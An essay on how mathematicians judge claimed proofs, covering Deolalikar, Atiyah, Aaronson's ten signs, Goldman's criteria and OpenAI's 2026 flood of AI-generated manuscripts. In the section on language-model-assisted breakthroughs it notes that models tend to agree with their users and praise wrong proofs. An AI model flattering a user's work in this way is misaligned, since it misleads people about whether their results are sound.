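Specialists took almost four years to certify Perelman's proof. When Vinay Deolalikar, a researcher at HP Labs, claimed in August 2010 to have settled P versus NP, they rejected his proof in about a week. In 2018, they rejected a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Michael Atiyah, one of the leading mathematicians of the twentieth century, within days. Rejection can be this quick because specialists only have to show that a proof fails somewhere, whereas certifying it requires them to confirm every step. Sometimes they can show that a proof fails without finding the faulty step.

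### Deolalikar's claim

P is the class of problems a computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's size. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check that quickly. The P versus NP question is whether the two classes are the same.

Science News' *Crowdsourcing peer review* gives the example of a salesman who has to visit n cities within a fixed mileage. Checking a route only requires adding up the miles, but the fastest known way to find one takes more than 2ⁿ steps, which is about 10³⁰ for 100 cities. Nearly all computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, and Deolalikar claimed to have proved it. P versus NP is another of the Clay Institute's million-dollar problems.

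According to MIT News' *3 questions*, he emailed his 103-page manuscript to other researchers on 6 August. Stephen Cook, who first formulated the problem, soon called it "a relatively serious claim". Someone put the manuscript online, and on 8 August Richard Lipton wrote about it on his blog in *A Proof That P Is Not Equal To NP?* (Lipton, 2010). Lipton had co-written the 1979 essay with De Millo and Perlis about the social process through which people come to believe proofs, and on his blog that process was unusually fast. About a dozen leading researchers dropped their other work to examine the paper, and readers posted more than 1,000 comments in a week.

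Deolalikar's paper was about k-SAT, the problem of choosing whether each variable is true or false so that every condition in a list is satisfied. Each condition joins k variables with "or", possibly after negating some of them, as in "x or y or not z". When k is 3 or more, a fast method for k-SAT would give a fast method for every problem in NP, and proving that k-SAT has no fast method would prove P ≠ NP.

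1. Suppose that a fast method exists. Using a theorem that describes P in the language of logic, Deolalikar argued that such a method can only produce sets of solutions that one can describe with relatively few independent parameters.
2. If one picks enough conditions at random, the solutions tend to fall into a huge number of widely separated clusters. Statistical physicists had studied these clusters closely. Deolalikar argued that describing them takes far more parameters.
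3. The two conclusions contradict each other, so no fast method exists.

### Why the proof proved too much

The decisive test was to replace k-SAT with k-XORSAT. This is the same problem with "exclusive or" in place of "or", so a condition holds when an odd number of its entries are true. If we write 1 for true and 0 for false, each condition becomes an equation in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. Take

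x + y + z = 1 and x + y + w = 0.

Adding these cancels x and y and leaves z + w = 1. A computer can keep eliminating variables this way until it solves the system or finds a contradiction. With n equations in n variables, this takes about n³ steps, so k-XORSAT is in P. Nothing similar works for k-SAT, because "x or y or z" only rules out all three variables being false.

But the solutions of a random k-XORSAT problem form the same kind of clusters. In the discussion under *Fatal Flaws in Deolalikar’s Proof?* (Lipton, 2010), a commenter familiar with the physics said that the theorem Deolalikar cited about clusters also holds for k-XORSAT, with different constants. If clusters were enough to show that k-SAT is hard, the same proof, with k-XORSAT in place of k-SAT, would show that k-XORSAT is hard too. Since k-XORSAT is easy, the proof had to contain a mistake.

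Lipton (2010), in *Deolalikar Responds To Issues About His P≠NP Proof*, says he has used this test to reject more of his own attempts than he cares to admit. A commenter there tells of a young professor who telephoned the number theorist Serge Lang with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Lang asked which properties of the zeta function the proof used. When the professor listed them, Lang replied that another function has all of those properties but does not satisfy the hypothesis, so the proof had to contain a mistake.

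Deolalikar answered that k-XORSAT did not threaten his proof, because its equations provide a short description of its solutions. Critics called this circular, because the solutions of k-SAT might also have a short description that nobody has found, and ruling that out would mean assuming that k-SAT is hard. In the comments on *The P≠NP “Proof” Is One Week Old* (Lipton, 2010), the mathematician Terence Tao compared the paper to a blueprint for a revolutionary car. Critics had noticed that the car, as designed, would run equally well on tap water, and the inventor had in effect replied that everyone knows cars can't run on water.

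The reviewers also found specific errors. Neil Immerman, whose theorem Deolalikar used, wrote to him that the proof relied on a restricted form of the logic that does not describe all of P. At best, Deolalikar had shown that a limited kind of fast method cannot solve k-SAT. Two other specialists had made very similar points.

Tao traced the trouble further, to Deolalikar's idea of a short description. A computer solving a problem uses many extra variables that are not in the problem itself. The full record of its working may have a short description even if the record without those variables does not. Deolalikar never said whether his descriptions could include extra variables. His argument about algorithms needed them, but his argument about k-SAT worked only without them. Tao thought that a precise definition would have exposed the conflict much sooner, probably to Deolalikar himself.

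By 15 August Lipton had reported a consensus that neither minor nor major changes would turn the paper into a proof. Deolalikar disagreed, saying he had fixed the errors and would send a revised version to a journal, but no accepted version has appeared. Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist then at MIT, complained to MIT News that the proof had become a moving target, because Deolalikar met each objection by promising to address it in the next draft.

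Neither Deolalikar nor Mochizuki accepted his critics' objection, but outsiders had more reason to believe Deolalikar's critics. Scholze and Stix had to simplify Mochizuki's theory before they could state their objection, so he could say that they had changed it. Deolalikar's critics used a standard problem that everyone agreed was easy to solve. Their objection left open whether P and NP are different, and most of them thought, as he did, that they are.

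### Atiyah and the Riemann hypothesis

On 24 September 2018, at the Heidelberg Laureate Forum, a yearly meeting of prizewinners and young researchers, Atiyah, then 89, said he had a simple proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which had been open for almost 160 years, says where the zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, can equal zero. Rumours of the proof had begun four days before the lecture. Cook (2018), a mathematician who blogs, wrote that day that he hoped the proof was real but had seen only highly sceptical reactions. Two days after the lecture, Lipton (2018), in *Reading Into Atiyah’s Proof*, wrote of "universal skepticism".

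In his short paper, Atiyah supposes that the zeta function has a zero where the Riemann hypothesis forbids one, and derives a contradiction using a function T, named after his former teacher John Todd. Readers could not work out what T was. The Aperiodical (2018), a mathematics news site, linked to an online discussion whose title was a request for its definition. Readers also noticed that the argument used almost nothing about the zeta function or the location of the supposed zero. So his proof also proved too much, since the same reasoning would have ruled out zeros where the hypothesis allows them, and mathematicians have found trillions there.

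Cook (2018), in *Riemann hypothesis, the fine structure constant, and the Todd function*, wrote that people would have dismissed anyone but Atiyah as a crank for making this claim. Cook had received many simple proofs of the hypothesis in the previous few days and assumed they were all worthless. Atiyah's fame got him a large audience and a few days of specialists' attention, which the people who sent those proofs could not expect.

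Atiyah's reputation was weak evidence that his proof was correct. He had won the Fields Medal in 1966 and the Abel Prize in 2004, mainly for work in geometry and topology, and he was now claiming a result in number theory. In the two years before his 2018 lecture, he had also announced a short solution to a problem about the six-dimensional sphere and a 12-page proof of a theorem whose original proof takes 255 pages, but specialists accepted neither. Once they had his paper on the Riemann hypothesis, they could judge the argument directly and had little need to consider his reputation.

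### Aaronson's ten signs

Aaronson had already written about how to decide, in ten minutes or less, whether a claimed solution to a famous problem is worth reading. In January 2008, after a well-publicised paper on comparing networks turned out to have a bug, Aaronson, in *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong*, offered this list:

1. The authors do not use TeX, the standard software for typesetting mathematics.
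2. They do not understand the question.
3. Their approach seems to prove something much stronger, perhaps even false, and they never discuss this.
4. It conflicts with a known impossibility result that they never mention.
5. Their claims have become vague by the end.
6. The paper goes straight into technicalities without a new idea.
7. It does not build on earlier work.
8. It spends a lot of space on standard material.
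9. It dwells on practical benefits or philosophical implications.
10. The methods seem too weak for the problem.

Deolalikar's paper looked respectable by several of these standards. Aaronson, in *Putting my money where my mouth isn’t*, called it well written and thought it contained new ideas, although the complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo saw none. The paper clearly failed one standard, because it proved too much. The logician Urquhart (2010), in *P NP buzz*, estimated that at least three-quarters of it consisted of general remarks and known results. He also pointed out that a crucial proposition had no proof. Aaronson thought the paper's methods were too weak. P ≠ NP would also settle much easier questions that nobody can yet answer, so he looked for Deolalikar's answers to those and did not find them.

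Atiyah's paper failed on the same two central points. It proved too much, and its methods looked far too simple. It also made little use of existing work on the zeta function. Atiyah linked his method to the value of a constant in physics, which comes close to dwelling on wider implications.

An outsider can check whether a paper is typeset in TeX or uses grand language, but these are weak evidence. Aaronson calls the strength of the methods the decisive test in many cases, but it is the hardest to apply. A commenter objected that a celebrated 2002 paper, which gave a fast way to check whether a number is prime, would have failed three of Aaronson's ten tests. Aaronson disagreed because he had seen a big new idea in it, a judgement few people outside his field could have made. He also warns that a paper can fail some of the tests and be right, or pass all ten and be wrong.

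An outsider can still use the most important sign indirectly, by watching whether there is an answer when a specialist asks why a proof doesn't also prove something false. In *The ethics of scientific betting*, Aaronson argues that someone who had really proved P ≠ NP could immediately explain why the proof fails for XORSAT.

### Goldman's five sources of evidence

Hardwig argued that a layman can rationally rely on an expert, but left open whom to trust when experts disagree. In *Experts* (2001), Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that can help a layman decide.

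| Evidence | Deolalikar | Atiyah |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments, including how well they answer each other | Failed: he did not convincingly explain why the proof would not apply to XORSAT | Failed: readers could not establish what T was |
| Agreement from other experts | Failed: Cook called the attempt serious, but the specialists who examined it did not find it correct | Failed: the reaction was almost uniformly sceptical |
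| Other experts' appraisal of the person, including credentials | Passed: he was a published researcher at a major laboratory | Passed: he had won the highest prizes in mathematics |
| Interests and biases | Little help: he stood to gain a prize, and his critics already believed his conclusion | Little help: he stood to gain a prize, and his critics had nothing obvious to gain |
| Track record | Mixed: he had done some related work but solved no comparable problem | Mixed: he had a great career but had made recent claims that failed |

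Both men did best on credentials and worst on evidence about the proof itself. When the two conflict, the evidence about the proof should usually count for more.

Philosophers have objected that a novice often needs some expertise to use criteria like these, most obviously when assessing the arguments. Goldman suggests that a novice who cannot judge an argument directly can still notice whether one side regularly answers the other's points. He admits that a quick, smooth reply may only show skill at debating.

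### How much an endorsement is worth

An example with invented figures shows why it matters whether experts reach their opinions separately. Suppose one in 1,000 announced proofs of famous problems is correct, and an expert who reads a proof endorses it half the time if it is correct and once in 1,000 times if it is wrong.

Out of a million such announcements, 1,000 are correct and 999,000 are wrong. The expert endorses 500 of the correct proofs and 999 of the wrong ones, so the chance that an endorsed proof is correct is 500/(500 + 999), or about 33%. Even with a very reliable expert, an endorsed proof is more likely wrong than right because wrong proofs so greatly outnumber correct ones.

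A second expert then reads the endorsed proofs independently. She endorses 250 of the 500 correct ones and about one of the 999 wrong ones, so a proof endorsed by both experts has about a 250/251, or 99.6%, chance of being correct. But if she just repeats the first expert's verdicts, she endorses all 1,499, and the chance stays at 33%. Real experts fall between these two cases, since a subtle flaw may fool both of them. Several groups, for example, studied Voevodsky's first paper without noticing its false lemma.

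Much of the early excitement about Deolalikar's paper came from Cook's description of it as "serious". In Communications of the ACM, Lipton recalls that he gave up his Sunday because Cook, who is very careful, had used that word. Lipton's post and the news coverage then spread Cook's judgement, which was only that the paper deserved a reading. In the comments on *Update on Deolalikar’s Proof that P≠NP* (Lipton, 2010), Impagliazzo said that two or three other claimed proofs about P and NP had appeared that month, and that this one stood out mainly for social rather than technical reasons. The objections were better evidence, because people who worked on different parts of the paper had found them.

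Aaronson gave outsiders another kind of evidence when he promised Deolalikar an extra $200,000 if the paper won the Clay prize. He had made the offer by 9 August, before studying the paper in detail. A commenter reasoned that if making his opinion clear was worth about $100 to Aaronson, he must have put the chance of paying at no more than 100/200,000, or 0.05%. The offer showed that his doubt was sincere, but some readers found it nasty or thought he wanted publicity. He later decided it had been counterproductive, because people interpreted it according to what they already thought of his motives.

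### Would these signs have dismissed Yitang Zhang?

Aaronson deliberately left the author's identity off his list of tests because he saw the danger that they would favor insiders and rule out a correct proof by an outsider. Yitang Zhang is a good case for checking whether they do. He was a lecturer at the University of New Hampshire in his fifties, and *Prime Gap*, Erica Klarreich's article of May 2013, describes him as virtually unknown to experts in his field.

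In late April 2013 Zhang sent the *Annals of Mathematics* a proof that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than 70 million. Nobody had previously proved this for any fixed bound. The twin prime conjecture is the same claim with a difference of exactly 2. The referees reported within three weeks. According to The Aperiodical's *"Bounded gaps between primes" by Yitang Zhang now available* (2013), Zhang submitted a revised version on 16 May, and the journal accepted it on 21 May.

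A reader who relied on Zhang's credentials and track record would have ignored him. The paper itself was a much better guide. It was clear, and Zhang wrote in the abstract that his method refined recent work by Daniel Goldston, János Pintz and Cem Yıldırım. They had shown that primes would have bounded gaps if someone could prove slightly more about how evenly primes are spread among different remainders. Zhang proved a restricted version of this that was just strong enough. Specialists therefore knew where to look for the new step, much as they had with Perelman's first preprint.

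In *Zhang's Theorem on Bounded Gaps Between Primes*, Goldston (2013) wrote that several experts had verified the proof with high confidence, but he still expected a probationary period of a few months. An online collaboration soon reduced Zhang's bound on the gaps from 70 million to 4,680, and later in 2013 James Maynard and Tao found a much simpler proof that gave a bound of 600.

Zhang's case supports judging a claim by its proof rather than by its author. But he had a doctorate in mathematics and wrote like a specialist, so his case is weak evidence about people with no training, or people whose methods have no connection with earlier work. In August 2010 the blog Computational Complexity (2010) asked whether any really hard problem had ever been solved suddenly after no progress at all, and admitted that the answer might only be clear in hindsight. We also know about Zhang because the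 editors read his paper, and nobody can count the correct proofs that specialists never opened.

### Which signs language models have made unreliable

In 2008 Aaronson thought that checking whether a paper was written in TeX would catch at least 60% of wrong breakthroughs. The test worked because people who had never learned to write like mathematicians usually hadn't learned the mathematics either. An AI chatbot can now give anyone correct notation, fluent technical English and a hundred pages of text, so these no longer show that the author has spent years in the field.

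*Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, a 2025 LessWrong post by eggsyntax, warns that a growing number of people mistakenly believe they have made an important discovery with the help of a large language model (LLM). It accepts that some of these discoveries may be real, but says that many more people have fooled themselves, and urges anyone who thinks they have a breakthrough to test it even if they feel confident. Models have broad knowledge and tend to agree with their users, so an author can easily mistake a model's praise for an expert's endorsement. If a model praises incorrect proofs as often as correct ones, its praise is no evidence that a proof is correct. Asking a second model with the same tendency may not help much either.

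A long bibliography also no longer shows that the author has built on earlier work, or even read it. AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026) reports a study in which papers written with language models cited a more diverse range of sources, including more books, but the researchers could not tell whether the citations were appropriate. It also mentions tests in which specialist AI legal research tools gave false information or misrepresented a real source 17% to 33% of the time.

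If plausible-looking wrong proofs became ten times as common, only about one proof in 10,000 would be correct, and a proof with one endorsement from the same expert would have about a 5% chance of being right, down from 33%. If models also make errors harder to spot, the expert will endorse more wrong proofs.

The fact that a model helped write a proof does not show that the proof is wrong. People could rely on Claude's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem because Lean had checked it. If no program has checked a proof, an outsider can still ask whether the same argument would also prove something false, and whether independent specialists have read it. But a model can write a fluent answer to an objection in seconds, so the useful evidence is whether the answer satisfied the specialist who objected.

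## OpenAI's mathematics of autumn 2026: results arriving faster than referees can read

A dozen leading researchers spent about a week on Deolalikar's paper. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts in a single day, and there are too few specialists to give each one that much attention. Less than five months earlier, OpenAI had announced a single major result only after outside mathematicians had checked it and written their own explanation of it.

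### The unit distance problem

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. Points spaced evenly along a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. A grid gives more pairs if one counts a longer distance. In a large square grid of points with whole-number coordinates, each point away from the edges has 16 others at distance √65, because 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7² and each sum gives eight directions. Counting from every point counts each pair twice, so there are about 8n pairs. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 turns the distance into 1.

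Some larger numbers are sums of two squares in many more ways, but the grid has to be big enough to contain the longer distances. The best version gives n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs for some constant C, and the exponent falls slowly towards 1 as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better.

OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that an internal model had disproved this. For infinitely many values of n, the model's construction gives at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is greater than zero and stays the same as n grows. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, showed that δ can be 0.014.

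The proof starts from the reason 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways. In the Gaussian integers, which are numbers a + bi with a and b whole and i² = −1, the primes 5 and 13 factor as 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Multiplying one factor of 5 by one factor of 13 gives either (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i or (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i, which correspond to the sums 4² + 7² and 8² + 1². The model replaced the Gaussian integers with more complicated number systems that have richer symmetries and so produce many more differences of length 1. Number theorists already had the tools to show that suitable systems exist, but they had not expected those tools to apply to points in the plane.

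The AI Track's *OpenAI Model Disproves Unit Distance Problem, Overturning 80-Year Assumption* names nine outside mathematicians who wrote the companion paper, among them Sawin, Noga Alon, Timothy Gowers and Melanie Matchett Wood. OpenAI had asked for the paper, so it was not an independent review in the usual sense. But the nine put their names to an explanation that other specialists could test, which is more than an anonymous referee does. In the paper, Thomas Bloom, one of the nine, asks whether we now understand discrete geometry better and answers with "a moderated yes". According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, several of the experts OpenAI consulted thought that a proof of Erdős's conjecture would have been far richer mathematically than a counterexample.

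In August OpenAI published its next release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a set of results on long-standing problems. It went less smoothly than the previous release because some mathematicians objected to how the papers credited earlier work. Scientific American reported their complaints in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*.

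### What the Navier–Stokes equations describe

On 8 September OpenAI announced a much more famous result. The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid such as water or air, treating it as continuous rather than made of molecules. For a fluid of constant density, the main equation is

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f.

Here u is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure, and f is any outside force, such as gravity or a propeller. The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid as the flow carries it along. The term νΔu is viscosity, or internal friction, which smooths out differences in speed between neighbouring regions. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow always stays smooth, or whether the speed somewhere can grow without limit in a finite time, which they call a singularity, or blowup. Real fluids can't move infinitely fast, so a singularity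 would mean the equations stop describing the fluid.

A single number y that changes with time can illustrate the struggle between growth and friction. Suppose that

dy/dt = y² − y + f.

The square makes y grow faster as y gets larger, −y acts as friction, and f is the outside force. With no force, a solution that starts at y = ½ decays to zero, because the friction is stronger than the square. A solution that starts at y = 2 is y = 2/(2 − eᵗ), which becomes infinite at t = ln 2, or about 0.69.

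Fluids are much harder to analyse. The term (u·∇)u resembles the square, but it only moves energy from place to place, so nobody could simply choose a fast enough start.

### Why the force has to be smooth

Navier–Stokes is another of the Clay Institute's million-dollar problems, and the institute accepts a proof of any one of four statements.

| Statement | Space | Outside force | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
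| A | Extends without limit | None | Every suitable smooth start leads to a flow that stays smooth |
| B | Repeats periodically | None | The same |
| C | Extends without limit | Smooth | For some smooth start and force, no smooth flow lasts for ever |
| D | Repeats periodically | Smooth | The same |

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims to prove statements C and D of the official problem description. In its construction, a fluid starts at rest and a smooth force acts on it. The fluid's total energy stays finite, but its speed becomes unbounded in a finite time. The solution is a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches into an ever thinner strand as it spins faster.

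A proof of C officially settles the problem but leaves statement A open. Both could be true, because A is only about fluids with no external force. A singularity that formed without any force would refute A and also prove C, since zero counts as a smooth force.

The difficulty in C is to design a flow for which the terms become enormous but cancel so precisely that the force needed to balance the equation stays smooth. If the force didn't have to be smooth, one could invent a flow that blows up and define f as whatever makes the equation balance. In the simple equation above, we can choose y = 1/(1 − t), which is infinite at t = 1. Its rate of change is 1/(1 − t)², which equals y², so those two terms cancel and leave f = y = 1/(1 − t). This force becomes infinite at the same moment as y, so we have only produced an infinite y by supplying an infinite force.

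Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, had come close. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes how they built singularities from an infinite sequence of layers, each a well-behaved solution with its own smooth force. When they combined the layers, the total force was no longer smooth enough. OpenAI's proof relies heavily on their approach.

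So does the work of Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic but collaborated with him privately. Twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, they published singularities with smooth forces for several related equations, most importantly the Euler equations, which are Navier–Stokes without viscosity. They also believed they had a singularity for a version of Navier–Stokes with weaker friction, but had not finished checking it in Lean.

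Buckmaster suggested that OpenAI might have benefited from work he and Alpöge had done using its models. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw this work before it was public, though it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use helped to train its models.

### A hundred and five hours

OpenAI started on 1 September, after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two of the Clay Institute's problems. It gave groups of AI agents different versions of each open problem, so some tried to prove that fluids stay smooth while others looked for a singularity. Nearly 100 agents working on an easier question found a singularity in the Euler equations, with no external force, in about 50 hours. The company then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution as a starting point. Occasionally it used a model to collect the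 most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others.

The successful group had around 10,000 agents running at once. It finished on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to formalize and verify the proof in Lean. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars.

The written version has 166 pages. The blogger Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimates how long it would have taken to formalize by hand. An old rule of thumb allows 40 hours per page of an undergraduate textbook. Cook supposes that a page of research takes 20 times as long, which gives 40 × 20 × 166 = 132,800 hours, or more than 60 years of full-time work for one person. The factor of 20 is a guess, but the work would take years even if that factor were several times too high. Thomas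 Hales and his colleagues spent about 20 person-years formalizing the proof of the Kepler conjecture.

On the day of the announcement, specialists could compare the formal statement with the official problem and run the Lean files. Anyone who does both needn't trust OpenAI, but the comparison takes more care than for Fermat's Last Theorem because the statement needs formal definitions of smoothness, energy and a flow in three dimensions. A slip in any of them could change its meaning. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, told Quanta he was thrilled that it "was solved". Neither he nor the other specialists Quanta quoted said they had worked through the paper's 166 pages, and Quanta added the condition that the result hold up to further scrutiny. No independent specialist seems to have published a complete review of the paper by December.

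The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue in *After Math* (2026) that OpenAI has given a certified answer to the problem but not a solution, which would be a proof that mathematicians can understand and use. This is partly a dispute about a word, since Fefferman used it differently. But Buckmaster's experience with the Euler equations suggests that the difference matters in practice. He and Alpöge had a Lean-verified proof by 22 August. Buckmaster called the first version that a language model produced the most horrendous proof he had ever read, and after more than two weeks of rewriting he still described one of their three papers as "AI slop" and apologised for it. They had wanted to spend longer on the writing, but published early because OpenAI had heard about their work.

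### 722 manuscripts

On 21 September, OpenAI said in a post, *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, that the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof had solved more than 100 long-standing problems. It did not identify the problems until it released the manuscripts on 6 October. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI had posed roughly 4,000 problems to the model and sorted the manuscripts into 372 families. Each family contains a main result and sometimes other proofs or consequences of it.

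The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which is central to understanding which problems computers can solve even approximately. They also include an answer to a question about operator algebras that had been open since the 1940s. OpenAI said that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, and that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said people should treat this last claim as unverified until they can use the model and repeat the results.

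About 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof. OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain errors. Within a day, on 7 October, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, as the site Retraction Watch reported. The error invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two used a construction that depended on that argument. OpenAI revised fourteen more, repairing proofs in some and correcting statements or clarifying assumptions in others. It keeps the earlier versions public, and each withdrawn paper carries a notice explaining the gap.

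The accounts differ on who found the error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that its own audit found it. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), relying on Scientific American, credits outside experts. Infobae adds that OpenAI later corrected other papers whose errors had invalidated their conclusions, but doesn't say how many.

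Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) counted 719 manuscripts in the repository after the withdrawals, still in 372 families. At the end of November, Infobae still put the share with Lean proofs at about 42%, although OpenAI had promised to add more.

We can't infer the error rate from these seventeen changes. They amount to about 2% of the manuscripts, but nobody could have read most of the rest in a day. The error rate also depends on what OpenAI did with the problems its model failed to solve, which is one reason Sutherland wants the company to publish them. Suppose, for illustration, that the model solved 340 of the 4,000 problems and produced convincing but wrong proofs for another 1,600. If OpenAI's checks caught 98% of the wrong proofs, 32 would remain, and the company would publish 372 results, about 9% of them wrong. All 32 would be among the roughly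 216 results without a Lean proof, so about 15% of those would be wrong. With half as many wrong proofs at the start, that share would be about 8%. An outsider can't choose between such scenarios without knowing how the model failed. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

The three withdrawals also show that errors in such a collection are not independent. If three papers rely on the same construction, they may give no more evidence than one, even if all three look correct. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, was not surprised that an error had spread this way.

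### How long would refereeing take?

Nobody knows how long a careful review of an average manuscript in the repository would take, so the figures in this table are only illustrative. They are calculated for a full-time referee who works 1,600 hours a year.

| Assumed hours per manuscript | Hours for 719 manuscripts | Years of full-time work |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14,380 | 9 |
| 100 | 71,900 | 45 |
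| 200 | 143,800 | 90 |

Producing 722 manuscripts at three hours each would take ChatGPT Pro fewer than 2,200 hours of thinking, and computers can do that work in parallel. People can also divide up the refereeing, but only among specialists in the right field, who already have other papers to review.

Lean proofs reduce the time needed for checking. If 42% of the manuscripts have one, and a specialist needs only 10 hours for each of these to compare the formal statement with the claim and decide whether the result matters, the middle estimate falls from 45 years to about 28. Nearly all of that time would go on the manuscripts without Lean proofs.

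Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts related to his field, number theory. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), only seven seemed relevant to him, and one had been verified in Lean. At 100 hours each, refereeing those seven would take him more than five months of full-time work. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo, a number theorist at the University of Connecticut, was overwhelmed just going through the list of abstracts, which fills about 40 pages.

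Other readers disagreed about the quality. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said that some of the texts were slop, and that he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Mathematicians have long protected their time by discarding such papers, as Scott Aaronson's ten signs illustrate. This no longer works when a company with a Lean-verified proof about Navier–Stokes sends hundreds of badly written papers, because its record makes them worth opening. Hector Pasten, in Chile, thought the papers he looked at cited other authors better than earlier ones had. Melissa Lee of Monash University said that a colleague could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems.

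### What the advisory group asked for

The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) has nine members, including the Fields medallists Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten. Gowers and another member, Wood, had helped to write the companion paper on unit distances. OpenAI first approached some of the nine about an external advisory board, and they agreed with the company to set up an independent group instead. Hairer (2026) writes in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that the members are unpaid and have accepted no limits on what they say in public, apart from the usual duty of confidentiality.

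AGMAI asked mathematicians what responsible release would mean and received more than 600 replies. In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (29 September 2026), the group first asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use. Because it expects them to continue anyway, it also recommends how to release the results. A mathematician who fully understands a result should post a preprint, submit it to a journal and give talks, as usual. The company has more to do if nobody understands the result. OpenAI said it had followed the group's advice, but Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* and International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* describe several omissions.

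| Recommendation | What OpenAI did in October |
|---|---|
| Release results as soon as possible | Published them 15 days after saying that it had them |
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | Used its own repository on GitHub, and said it was looking at alternatives |
| Name the model and publish the prompts | Did neither |
| Summarise the model's reasoning for each result | Did so for 10 of the 372 families |
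| Give the time and estimated cost for each result | Gave an average |
| Formalize proofs as far as possible | Supplied Lean proofs for about 42% of main results |
| Say how many comparable problems the model failed to solve, and how people chose them | Gave the total number of problems, about 4,000 |
| Cite related ideas and write readable papers | Released papers of uneven quality, and promised better ones |
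| Pay for work on understanding the results | Promised workshops and conferences, without dates |

OpenAI has not explained how it chose the problems. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some questions were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. They suspect that the model generated them. If so, a claim to have solved an "open problem" may mean only that nobody had asked the question before. OpenAI did not reply when the magazine asked about this.

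Engadget also wrote, incorrectly, that the advisory group had confirmed the breakthroughs. International Business Times reports that the group has not endorsed the findings, and its published task was to advise on their release. An outsider who heard that Gowers, Hairer and Witten were involved could easily have thought that nine experts had endorsed the findings, when none had.

### The case for publishing quickly

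OpenAI says it publishes early to inform people about the pace of AI progress and to give mathematicians time to prepare and adapt. Another reason, which helps explain why even AGMAI wants prompt release, is that if a company keeps a correct proof secret, someone else may spend years on a problem that is already solved. A public proof may also help other mathematicians make progress. Some welcomed the October release. Michael Douglas, a mathematician at Harvard, said that it marked the start of a new era and surpassed even the Navier–Stokes proof.

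OpenAI could have done all this without publishing every result at once. Townsend thought it should have started with the manuscripts that had Lean proofs. It could still have published a list of the other problems, marked as unverified, to warn anyone working on them. Specialists would have learned almost as much about the pace of progress, with less than half as much to read at first. The sign error was found within a day, so even a short delay for more checking might have kept three faulty papers out of the collection.

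More than 8,000 mathematicians signed a statement criticising OpenAI's September announcement for leaving no time to write the results up properly or cite earlier work. After the October release, the Association for Human Mathematics said that publishing over 700 files at once displayed power rather than scholarship, and asked mathematicians to stop working with the company.

### Tao on what solving problems is for

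In a lecture at Caltech on 9 October called "Math 2.0", Terence Tao argued that solving problems has been one of the most visible aims of mathematical research but is only a means to broader ends. The Indian Express quotes him as saying that blindly getting better only at solving problems is "now actively harmful to the long-term health of mathematics". Soha's *'Thần đồng toán học' Terence Tao kêu gọi chuyển sang Toán học* reports that he said in a later talk at Harvard that mathematicians should leave more of the technical search for solutions to AI and concentrate on asking new questions and explaining why theorems are true.

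Solving more problems could harm mathematics. For most of its history, a person who solved a hard problem usually came to understand it, so rewarding solutions also rewarded understanding. Once a machine can find the solution, the reward can go to whoever publishes first, even if nobody understands it. Buckmaster and Alpöge's rushed papers are an example. Thurston, too, had seen that a stream of strong theorems can drive people out of a field when they can't follow the proofs.

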